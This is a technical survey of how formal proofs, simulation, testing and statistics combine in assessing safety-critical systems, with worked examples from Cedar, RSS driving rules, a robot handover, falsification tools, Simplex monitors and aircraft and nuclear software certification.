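### Cedar's model and its production code

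Amazon Web Services planned for differences between its formal model and its code when it developed Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe writing a model of the language in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language. They proved, for example, that Cedar refuses a request whenever an applicable rule forbids it. Customers use a separate program written in Rust, a more common language.

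The team chose not to deploy the Lean model because few programmers know Lean and the language lacks many useful libraries. Tools for proving Rust programs directly could not yet handle enough of Rust. So the team proved properties of the model and now tests whether the production code agrees with it. The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs 5,714 and the production code 15,693. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most generate millions of random inputs. The tests that compare the production code with the model give both programs the same rules, data and requests.

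While writing the proofs, the team found four bugs, all in the validator, which checks rules for errors before anyone uses them. Testing found another 21. The team found ten of these when the model and the production code gave different results. They found the other eleven by testing general properties on the production code alone, such as whether printing a rule and reading it back produces the same rule.

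Sometimes the proved model was wrong. For example, it rejected "::", a legitimate abbreviation in internet addresses, which the production code accepted. Testing also showed that the two programs measured the length of a text differently. Neither was clearly wrong, because the specification had not defined how to measure length. A flag emoji is one visible symbol, but computers store it as two numbered characters that take up eight bytes. The team concluded that the length feature would confuse users more than it helped them, and removed it.

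Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. In three cases the random generator never produced an input that triggered the bug, in three it did not produce malformed inputs, and in three nobody had tested the relevant function. One of these bugs made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which were so rare that random testing was extremely unlikely to produce one. The team found the bug when Lean required a proof that the validator always finishes.

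Proof found four bugs and testing found 21, and neither method would have found all 25. The counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the tests also covered the part that reads rules, which had no model, and because a flaw in the validator's design may matter more than a lost comment in a printed rule.

Random tests are only as good as the generator that produces them. In *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that can produce every whole number but returns 0 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, halving the probability for each successive number. It would produce a number above 30 only about once in two billion attempts. The Cedar team reports that it took about six months to get a working draft of its handwritten generator, which it has had to maintain ever since.

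Ng and colleagues automatically derived a new generator for Cedar from a formal description of valid rules, and used an AI model to prove facts about how often it produces certain inputs. For example, at least 27% of the data descriptions it generates allow more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, if the settings permit such descriptions. They used the same library to test Strata, a language for proofs about programs, and found 37 bugs. Nine were in the specifications, and they found some of these only when they tried to prove their generators correct.

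### Measuring the values in a safety formula

Cedar's developers can compare the model with the code automatically because both are programs. When a model describes cars and roads, engineers have to compare it with measurements. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, depends on several such measurements. One of its rules defines how far an automated car must stay behind the car in front.

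The proof about the braking controller concerned a stationary obstacle, but here the obstacle is moving and may brake. RSS assumes the worst within stated limits. The front car brakes at a rate of up to *b*_f until it stops. The rear car notices only after a response time *ρ*, during which it may still accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*_r. If the cars start at speeds *v*_r (rear) and *v*_f (front), the rear car needs a gap of at least

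*d* = *v*_r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*_r + *aρ*)²/(2*b*_r) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f),

or no gap at all if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and *a* is 2 m/s², *b*_r is 4 m/s² and *b*_f is 8 m/s². With a response time of half a second, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then covers another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. With a response time of one second, the required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25, or about 57 metres.

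Manufacturers can limit their own cars' acceleration in software and measure their response time and braking on a test track, with worn tyres and a full load. They cannot control how hard the car in front brakes, so they have to estimate it from driving data. Cameras above roads and sensors on test vehicles record the speeds of other cars, and engineers can use these to calculate how hard each one braked. They can then choose a value that drivers almost never exceed.

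This is difficult because ordinary traffic contains few emergency stops, and the hardest braking on record may be well below what the cars can do. By the rule for tests without failures, engineers need about 30,000 recorded emergency stops, none exceeding 8 m/s², to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 exceeds that limit. The recordings also have to come from the kinds of roads and vehicles the car will meet.

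If a value is wrong, the car can crash despite the proof. Suppose that it keeps the gap of 40.4 metres calculated for a half-second response, and that the front car makes an emergency stop:

| What is really the case | Gap the car needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | 41 km/h |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 38 km/h |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 23 km/h |

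The table assumes that the rear car accelerates until it starts to brake. If the rear car holds its speed, it narrowly avoids the third collision but not the first two. All three collisions also require the front car to brake unusually hard. If the front car brakes at only 4 m/s², the rear car stops in time even with the slower response or the weaker brakes. Since emergency stops are rare, a fleet with a wrong value could drive for years without a crash revealing the mistake. Engineers can find the mistake much sooner if they keep measuring braking and response times.

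Choosing extreme values for every parameter would make the gaps larger, so each lane would carry fewer cars. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane moving at 20 m/s can carry about 1,590 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres and about 1,170 with gaps of 56.5 metres. Other drivers would also cut into the longer gaps.

### A formal model, a simulator and ten volunteers

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, proposed checking the same requirement with several methods and tracing the cause of any disagreement, an approach they call corroborative verification and validation. The cause may be an error in the description of the system, in the translation of the requirement, or in a tool. Engineers correct the error and repeat the comparison.

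They tried it on a robot that hands an object to a person during the assembly of a table. The robot lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. In a factory, at least 95% of handovers should succeed, while 60% would be enough for research. The three methods disagreed at first:

| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
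| Formal model, checked exhaustively | almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation with the robot's own control code | 80% (80 of 100) | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Trials with ten volunteers | 88% (88 of 100) | not repeated |

In simulation, the robot dropped the object in 20% of attempts, a failure the formal model did not allow for. The researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. The formal model should therefore have included drops, but the simulator produced too many of them. In the trials with volunteers, the robot dropped the object twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the object's position three times. The researchers adjusted the simulator until these failures occurred about as often as in the trials.

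Entering the measured sensor errors into the formal model still gave a success rate of almost 100%. The reason was that the model let each sensor try again and again until the robot's time ran out, whereas the researchers had measured errors per handover. When they allowed only one reading per handover, the result fell to

(1 − 0.071) × (1 − 0.031) ≈ 0.90.

Adding the 2% of dropped objects lowered this to 88.2%. The last 0.2% came from the simulator, where the robot's control program crashed in one of 500 runs because it could not connect to the software that plans movements. Nobody saw this in the trials, and it may never happen on the real robot, but the researchers included it to be cautious.

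Another disagreement exposed a fault in how a requirement had been written. The robot was required to hand over the object if the person was ready. The simulated robot met this requirement in all 446 relevant runs, while the real one failed in 10 of 98. The simulator's check had defined "ready" as "the sensors indicate readiness", so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

The three final results were bound to be close because the researchers had put the failure rates from the trials into both the model and the simulator. With 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 80% to 93%, far wider than the 0.2 percentage points between the methods. The trials alone show that the robot misses the 95% target, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials would have given a similar success rate without the other methods. Comparing the methods was more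 useful for finding a crash, a misleading check and a wrong assumption about the sensors. To test the corrected model independently, the researchers would have to predict the result of a new trial before running it, for example one with different people or a heavier object.

### When methods share a mistake

Methods that agree may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a formal model and a simulator each miss 10% of the faults in a system. If they miss faults independently, only 1% go undetected, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do. In the second case, the engineers are also more confident than they would have been with one method.

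Webster and colleagues advise against relying on a proof and a simulation that share a formal model, because an error in the model affects both. They cite a team that wrote its formal model and simulator independently for this reason. Real trials offer further protection because they use people's actual behaviour, such as how someone pulls on a table leg, which a programmer's mistake cannot alter.

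Even independently built models usually start from the same written requirements, and the same people may choose the trial conditions. Poddey and colleagues imagine an all-knowing observer who could state exactly which systems serve their purpose. Validation would then only require checking a system against that statement. Without such an observer, if everyone overlooks the same need, all their methods can agree on a system that does not meet it.

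In the handover study, for example, one requirement is that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. The formal model met this requirement with probability 1, and the simulation met it in all 53 relevant runs. But the formal model assumed that the sensors never wrongly indicate that a person is ready, because the trials had recorded no such error. The trials could not have recorded one, since every volunteer had practised the task and was ready every time. The simulator's check also relied on the sensors to determine who was ready. The two perfect results are therefore almost no evidence of what the robot would do if someone looked away and a sensor failed to detect it.

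Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because two contradictory results cannot both be right, even if the methods have much in common. Agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the methods could have disagreed. For the handover, the researchers could make disagreement possible by asking some volunteers to look away or take their hand off the object at the last moment, and recording whether the robot still lets go.

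## How do formal methods guide experiments?

In the handover study, the researchers used their specification to judge results they already had. Engineers can also use a formal specification to choose the next experiment, and a formal model to work out how many runs they need and what to keep measuring once the system is in service.

### Turning a run into a number

A vehicle might be required to always stay more than 5 metres from the car in front. A pass/fail test doesn't show how close the vehicle came to breaking this rule. Engineers therefore give each run a score, called its robustness, by subtracting 5 from the smallest distance in metres during the run. A run with a smallest distance of 9 metres scores 4, and a run with a negative score breaks the rule.

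A program can calculate the score if engineers write the requirement in a suitable language, such as signal temporal logic. Each basic condition compares a measurement with a limit, and its score is the margin between them. "Always" takes the smallest score over time and "eventually" takes the largest, while "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The aircraft are safe if either separation is large enough, so the score at each moment is the larger of the two margins. If they are 300 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet vertically at the worst moment, the margins are −200 and 80, and the run scores 80.

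Corso and colleagues warn that measurements with large values can dominate the score. Suppose that a car must keep either its engine below 3,000 revolutions per minute or its speed below 35 km/h. A run that peaks at 2,600 revolutions per minute and 30 km/h has margins of 400 and 5, so it scores 400, the larger of the two. If the speed rises to 40 km/h, the score is still 400, even though the speed condition has failed.

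### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a directed search for a run of the system that breaks its specification. It usually goes as follows:

1. Engineers describe the possible situations with a few numbers, such as when the car in front brakes and how hard.
2. A program picks values for these numbers, simulates the run and calculates its score.
3. An optimisation algorithm uses the scores so far to pick the next values.
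4. The search ends when a run scores below zero or the budget of simulations runs out.

In the first run, the car in front might brake gently, for a score of 4. Harder braking lowers the score to 1, and the same braking while the vehicle behind is accelerating lowers it to 0.4. The algorithm then tries similar values and finds a run that scores −0.2, in which the gap shrank to 4.8 metres. Pass/fail results alone would not have distinguished the first three runs, which all passed.

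An algorithm that always moves to a lower score can get stuck at a run that scores lower than its neighbours but is still safe. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a higher score. If the score rises by *r*, the algorithm accepts the new run with probability exp(−*βr*), where *β* is a number that engineers usually increase during the search. With *β* = 2, it accepts a move from a score of 1 to 1.5 about 37% of the time. Other algorithms look for the most likely failure. Engineers used this approach to stress-test the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

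Developers of falsification tools compare them in a yearly competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which eight tools searched for inputs that violated requirements in models including an automatic gearbox, a line of five cars and a pacemaker. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. An organiser independently checked the submitted inputs where the checking software allowed it. Violations are easy to check because anyone can rerun the simulation with the same input.

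No tool was best overall. One requirement was that a car must stay below a speed limit for 20 seconds. When all the tools had to use the same input format, random search, ARIsTEO and ATheNA failed to find a violation in any of their ten attempts. GLLMPro, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, found one in its first simulation every time. Its prompts included the signal names, so GPT-5 could probably infer that full throttle would break a speed limit. But on a more complicated requirement about the gaps between the five cars, random search found a violation in all ten attempts, after 37 simulations on average, while GLLMPro found one in only seven of its ten attempts.

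### Why a failed search is not a proof

Random search, ARIsTEO and ATheNA had a combined budget of 45,000 simulations but missed a speed limit violation that GLLMPro found immediately. No tool found a violation of a pressure requirement for a steam condenser, but one may still exist.

One entry, Part-X, also estimates the share of all inputs that break a requirement, with 95% confidence bounds. One requirement is that the gearbox must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it. In the fixed input format, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero for this requirement, even though it had found violations in all ten attempts. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs break the requirement. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse these bounds in depth.

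Testers often measure coverage, which is how thoroughly their tests fill the space of possible inputs or states. Coverage describes the tests, so engineers need a further assumption before they can conclude anything about the system. Dang (2018) overstates what coverage shows by presenting it as a way to quantify how correct a system is when a search finds no bug. Suppose the car in front may brake at any time in the first 10 seconds, and testers try 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. Each test gets a score, which is negative if the vehicle violates the requirement. Every untested time is within 1 second of a tested one. If the lowest score is 0.4, and the engineers can prove that moving the braking time by up to a second changes the score by at most 0.3, no braking time can score below 0.1. The six tests and this limit together prove the requirement for this model. Without the limit, the score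 could drop below zero between two tests, for instance if a small delay makes the vehicle change lanes.

This approach becomes impractical when there are many inputs. In the model with five cars, the throttle and the brake are each set 20 times during a run, so a run depends on 40 numbers. Trying every combination of six values for each number would take about 10³¹ runs.

Testers can instead measure coverage, the share of the states engineers can describe that their runs have visited. The system may be unable to reach most of these states, so coverage may never approach 100%. Corso and colleagues describe a rule for stopping when new runs add little coverage, but the search method may just be bad at reaching the remaining states.

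### Generating tests from a model

Engineers can also derive tests from a model of what the system should do. For each step in the model, a program finds inputs that lead to it, gives the same inputs to the real system and compares its responses with the model's. Engineers can find these inputs by having a model checker try to prove that the model never takes the step. Because the claim is false, the checker produces a counterexample, which contains the inputs for the test.

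The lift interlock shows that finding a fault can depend heavily on where the tests come from. Aviation standards use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each signal can change the outcome by itself. When someone has called the lift in normal operation, nine tests achieve this for the eight door signals. In one test all the signals are "yes", and in each of the other eight a different signal is "no". One of the nine has only the fourth door unlocked, the state in which the faulty circuit starts the motor.

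Now suppose the testers measure coverage on the faulty circuit, which ignores the lock sensor on the fourth floor. The circuit has only seven door signals, so eight tests are enough. The testers can leave the fourth door locked throughout, reach 100% coverage and miss the fault. Coverage of a program or circuit cannot reveal a condition that its designers left out. In *Assurance for Complex Systems*, Rushby and Shankar ask whether high MC/DC coverage is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. If tests written from the requirements also cover the whole program, the requirements are probably detailed, but they may still be wrong.

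Engineers testing a physical system can search its model first and reserve their limited track time for the runs in which the model barely meets the requirement. Aerts, Tong Minh and colleagues (2018) look for inputs at which a slight deviation in the output might violate the requirement. A run that meets the requirement by 0.4 metres in simulation is a better use of the track than one that meets it by 4 metres, because the real vehicle has to differ from the model by only 40 centimetres to fail.

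### Estimating a probability by simulation

Some requirements allow occasional failures, such as the target of 95% successful handovers for the factory robot. In statistical model checking, a tool runs a probabilistic model many times at random, checks each run against the formal specification and counts the failures. Let *p* be the model's true failure probability and *p̂* the share of *k* runs that fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by *ε* or more to at most 2exp(−2*kε*²). To estimate *p* to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the engineers need this limit to be no more than 0.05, so

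*k* ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns et al., 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. It uses the exact distribution of the number of failures and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same accuracy. Neither this number nor the earlier one depends on how many states the model has. Checking every state of the five-vehicle model would take almost 300 years, but a statistical estimate needs no more runs for five vehicles than for one.

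Many tools do not achieve their stated confidence level. Budde and colleagues examined ten tools that set the number of runs automatically and found that only two used a provably sound method by default. A common mistake is to recalculate the confidence interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. If the first few runs all succeed, the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, and the tool stops far too early.

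Rare events cause a similar error even with a fixed number of runs. In one experiment, Budde and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals, each from 500 runs, for an average that depended on an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Only about 39% of the intervals contained the true average, because the event never occurred in most sets of runs.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

An estimate to within 0.01 is of little use if the real failure probability is one in a million. Engineers need an error small compared with the probability. To estimate a rate to within 20%, the precision Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, they need about 96 failures. At one failure in a million runs, that takes 96 million runs, or about three years if each run lasts a second.

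Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose that a vehicle crashes only if the road is icy and the car in front makes an emergency stop, and that each of these independently has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Crashes then have a probability of one in a million. The engineers can raise both probabilities to ½ in the simulation, so that a quarter of the runs end in a crash. Each crash counts only as much as its real probability divided by its simulated one:

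(1/1,000)² / (½)² = 0.000004.

If 72 of 288 runs crash, the estimate is 72 × 0.000004 / 288, which is one in a million. These 288 runs give the same accuracy as 96 million ordinary ones.

The method can badly underestimate the crash rate if the engineers overlook a cause of failure. Suppose that low sun blinds the camera and causes a crash on one journey in 100,000, and that the engineers did not make low sun more frequent in the simulation. The true crash rate is then 11 in a million, not one in a million. But 288 runs have only about a 0.3% chance of including a crash caused by low sun, so almost every study of this size would still give an estimate of about one in a million.

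The ideal simulation would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but engineers could build it only if they already knew which failures can occur and how likely each one is. In practice, they learn from failures they have found, perhaps by falsification. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe. A simulation built around that failure could miss others, such as those that occur in low sun.

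### Models with measured probabilities

Statistical model checking shows how a model behaves if its probabilities are right, but engineers usually have to estimate those probabilities from tests. *Probabilistic Model Checking Techniques for the Verification and Synthesis of Software Systems* (Alasmari, 2021) describes how to carry the uncertainty in the estimates through to the verified result. Engineers build a Markov model, in which the system moves between states with given probabilities, and represent the unknown probabilities as variables. A model checker derives a formula for the property of interest from the model. Engineers then use confidence intervals from component tests to calculate a confidence interval for the formula's value.

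Suppose a lift's doors reopen if either a camera or a pressure strip on the door's edge detects an obstruction. If the camera misses an obstruction with probability *a*, the strip misses it with probability *b*, and they miss independently, the doors close on it with probability *ab*. In 1,000 tests of each, the camera misses 20 obstructions and the strip misses 5. The best estimate of *ab* is then 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000.

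*a* is at most 3.07% and *b* is at most 1.16%, each with 97.5% confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, so *ab* is at most about 3.6 in 10,000. If the requirement is 2.5 in 10,000, the best estimate meets it but the upper limit does not, so the evidence does not yet support the claim.

The engineers can run 4,000 more tests. If the miss rates stay the same, testing the camera would lower the limit to about 2.8 in 10,000, which is still too high, whereas testing the strip would lower it to about 2.3. Alasmari's VERACITY method automates this choice, based on how strongly each component affects the result and how much it costs to test. Its case studies were a tele-assistance service and an online shop. Alasmari also extended the interval calculation to larger models and applied it to a foreign-exchange system and a cloud-based application.

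The interval allows for errors in *a* and *b*, but not in the formula. For example, a dog's lead too thin for the camera to detect may also be too soft to press the strip. If the camera missed every obstruction that the strip missed, the doors would close on about 50 obstructions in 10,000, far above the calculated limit.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

One assumption of the lift calculation is that the camera and the strip are independent. Rushby and Shankar recommend formal methods partly because a proof requires engineers to list all such assumptions. Engineers can then ask what could make each assumption false and what would happen if it were.

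A runtime monitor, a simple component that checks whether a stated condition still holds, can check some assumptions while the system runs. Rushby and Shankar would monitor the claims in the assurance case. They see no point in monitoring whether software meets its written requirements, because aviation's certification process already ensures that it does, and the problems are in the requirements.

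The braking proof assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s². A monitor could compare that figure with the deceleration measured in every hard stop. The manufacturer would then learn how often the assumption fails on real roads, including roads where nobody had tested the brakes.

Preventing a crash is harder, because the vehicle needs a warning before it has to brake hard. Gentle braking may not show that grip is low, since a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of deceleration can still provide the 2 m/s² of an ordinary stop. The monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs such as rain, temperature or slipping wheels, and engineers need to test how well these signs predict grip.

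A reliable monitor would let the vehicle drive faster. Suppose the vehicle can detect obstacles 60 metres ahead and makes a decision every half-second. If its speed is always limited for a wet road, with braking of 3 m/s², it can travel at no more than 63 km/h. With a monitor that detects wet roads, it can travel at 80 km/h in the dry and slow to 63 km/h only when the road is wet.

### The Simplex design

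Engineers can also use a monitor to contain a component that nobody can verify. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system. At each decision, a monitor checks whether a simple, verified controller could still keep the system safe if it waited until the next decision to take over. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

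For the vehicle, the complex controller could be a neural network, and the simple one could simply apply the brakes. The monitor would apply the condition from the braking proof, which requires a little over 54 metres of free road at 20 m/s. Because the proof allows for the engine's maximum acceleration, it holds whatever the network commands, though it still depends on the assumptions about brakes and distances.

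The vehicle loses some performance in return, because the simple controller can only stop where the network might have steered smoothly around the obstacle. Engineers also need a rule for handing control back to the network, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues include a return to normal behaviour in their description of monitoring.

False alarms add another risk, because a car may run into the back of a vehicle that stops without warning. A monitor that checks twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly reports an obstacle, each vehicle brakes hard for no reason about once every 139 hours, and a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day does so about 72 times a day. The engineers could require two alarms in a row, which would prevent most false alarms caused by brief sensor errors. But the vehicle might then accelerate for another half-second before braking, so it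 would need about 69 metres of free road instead of 54.

The part that decides which component is in control can also fail. Rushby and Shankar describe an Airbus A340 that ran critically low on fuel in certain tanks near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped, and the crew landed at Amsterdam. Two computers managed the aircraft's fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had faults, and the system selected the one that could not send any. The backup systems did not take over because the computers did not report that both had failed.

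A Simplex monitor depends just as much on the information it receives. If the vehicle's only radar fails to detect a parked trailer, the network and the monitor both receive a reading of a clear road, and the simple controller never takes over.

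## How are proofs and test results combined into one judgement?

The safety evidence for a vehicle with a Simplex monitor consists of a proof about the simple braking controller and test results for the neural network. The people who decide whether the vehicle may carry passengers want to know the probability that it will crash. The proof rules out every collision within its model, but it can't provide that probability because it doesn't show how often the model will be wrong.

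Aviation regulators have faced this mismatch for decades. DO-178C, their main guidance on aircraft software, sorts programs into levels by the harm a failure could cause and sets objectives for developers to meet, such as tracing each piece of code to a requirement. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) count 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D.

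Rushby asked about an earlier edition how meeting more objectives could lower a failure rate. Level C is for software that may fail about once in 100,000 flight hours, Level B about once in 10 million, and Level A about once in a billion. Under the current counts, Level B adds seven objectives to Level C, and Level A adds two more. Each step would have to make the software 100 times more reliable, and nothing in the objectives explains why it would. For example, Level A adds MC/DC testing, which measures coverage rather than failure rate.

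### The probability that software is fault-free

In 2000, Bev Littlewood of City University in London proposed that developers who meet more objectives give people better reason to believe that their program has no dangerous fault, and so will never fail dangerously however long it runs. In his view, they don't show that it fails less often. A program can meet its written requirements and still have a dangerous fault, because the requirements may be wrong. It can also be free of dangerous faults but have harmless ones, such as a misspelt message.

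A proof makes it more likely that a program is fault-free in this sense, though not certain. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the program is fault-free, and *q* for the probability that it fails on a random demand if it does have a fault. A fault-free program survives every demand. A faulty one survives each demand with probability 1 − *q*. The chance of surviving *n* independent demands is therefore

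*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The table uses *q* = 0.0001 and shows how much difference *p* makes:

| Demands | Chance of no failure if *p* = 0.9 | Chance of no failure if the program certainly has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | less than 0.01% |

If a system has probability *p* of being fault-free, its chance of never failing is at least *p*, however many demands it faces. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. To be 90% sure that it never fails, engineers could show that it fails at most about once in 100,000 demands, which would take about 300,000 failure-free trials at 95% confidence. A 90% probability of being fault-free gives at least the same assurance. That probability also applies to a customer who meets the same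 demands in different proportions, whereas a measured failure rate does not.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the probability that a program is fault-free by considering all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same problem. The probability is the share of these programs that are fault-free, each weighted by how likely the process is to produce it. It therefore has a meaning even though any given program either has a fault or doesn't. Nobody can count that share, so in practice an assessor has to estimate it.

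### Extending confidence in stages

A 90% chance that aircraft software has no fault would not reassure passengers if a possible fault could be very serious. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine software that, if faulty, fails catastrophically on 1% of flights. A thousand test flights would almost certainly expose such a fault, but would probably miss one that causes a failure once in a million flights. A new aircraft type may make only about 1,000 flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by 2014.

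Rushby and colleagues argue that when an aircraft type enters service, authorities need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the type's whole life. If nothing goes wrong, those flights add to the evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

Suppose again that *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.0001. After 1,000 test flights without a failure, the probability that the software is fault-free rises from 90% to 90.9%, by Bayes's theorem. This gain is small, but the chance of completing the next 1,000 flights without a failure is already 99.1%. The probability of being fault-free is 96.1% after 10,000 failure-free flights and 99.9% after 50,000.

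Staging limits how many people depend on the software before a fault appears, but it doesn't remove the fault. In this example, the aircraft type still has about a 9% chance of a catastrophic failure if it flies for long enough, and passengers on the early flights bear part of that risk. Rushby and colleagues suggest that *p* might have to exceed 0.99. Assessors would also have to justify *p* again after every software update.

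They present their theory as an explanation of how aircraft certification already works, and they proposed experiments to test it. In one experiment, certifiers would imagine 100 systems that had met a certain group of objectives and say how many might ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. The most critical aircraft software has a good record, which fits the theory but would also fit software that has faults and very rarely fails.

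### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write programs for the same task. In a protection system with two such programs, or channels, either can shut the plant down, so the system fails to act only if both miss the danger. If each channel misses one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss about one in a million.

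In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million tests on 27 versions, written separately at two universities from the same specification. Versions failed on the same test more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers also found in later experiments that engineers cannot assume independence.

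The likely reason is that some demands are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each program fails on 10% of these and on none of the others. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if the programs fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all demands, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times the figure obtained by multiplying their failure rates, although it is still ten times better than one program alone. In general, engineers have to add the covariance of the two programs' difficulties to the product, and they seldom know it. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the evidence shows that writing separate programs helps on average, but it does not let an assessor calculate how much it helps a particular system.

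### Pairing a complex program with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim plausibly that it has no faults, so its target was a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so assessors might believe that its design has no faults.

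Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *a* be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *b* the probability that B is not fault-free. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault.
2. Assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B has a fault.
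3. Whether B has a fault is a fact about B as a whole, and it is the same for every demand. If A fails, the demand may have been a hard one, but a hard demand cannot put a fault into B. For known values of *a* and *b*, the two events are therefore independent, and the bound is *a* × *b*.

With *a* = 1/1,000 and *b* = 1/100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Testing can support a claim of one in 1,000, and proof can help to justify the claim about B.

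An assessor does not know *a* and *b*, and beliefs about them may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Suppose the assessor considers two cases equally likely. In one, the developers understood the requirements, *a* is 0.0002 and *b* is 0.002. In the other, they did not, *a* is 0.0018 and *b* is 0.018. The averages are still 1/1,000 and 1/100, but the average of the two products is 1.64 in 100,000, which is 64% more than the product of the averages.

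Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a wrong requirement or a shared sensor. They assume that if such a cause exists, the system fails on every demand. If *C* accounts for all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs, the bound becomes approximately *C* + *ab*. They suggest 1/100,000 for *C*, the recommended limit in British nuclear guidance for claims about common causes. The total is then about 2 in 100,000. Better channels could not bring it below *C*, so even if *a* and *b* were both 1/10,000, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

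The calculation also applies, with some changes, to a complex system with a simple monitor, such as the Simplex vehicle. Because the network and the monitor share one radar, *C* must include the chance that the radar misses an obstacle, and that chance may be much larger than *ab*.

Littlewood and the statistician Andrey Povyakalo found another bound, which requires no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that *a* is below 1/10,000, and 90% confident that *b* is, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. They summarise this as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The remaining 15% is a large doubt for a nuclear plant, and the bound does not limit how high the failure probability could be if that doubt is justified.

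### Where the probabilities come from

One objection is that someone has to supply the 1/100. Rushby proposed that an assessor could reach a figure of about 1/10,000 for a thoroughly verified program. He divided this figure among the ways a proof can mislead, according to his own ranking of them, and assigned only about 1/100,000 to flaws in the proof tool. Littlewood and Rushby admitted that, because the approach was new, they had little idea what values assessors would choose.

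Strigini and Povyakalo explain why expert judgement is weak here. People estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true failure rate of a reliable one. Even products that never failed may have contained faults that no demand triggered.

The little evidence that exists supports caution. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three of the verified distributed systems they studied, so an assessor who gave each a 1% chance of being faulty would have been badly wrong. However, these systems were only research prototypes.

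Conservative Bayesian inference is a partial answer. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use the prior that gives the worst prediction among those consistent with these beliefs. Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to an assessor who can defend a value of *p* but has no idea what *q* is.

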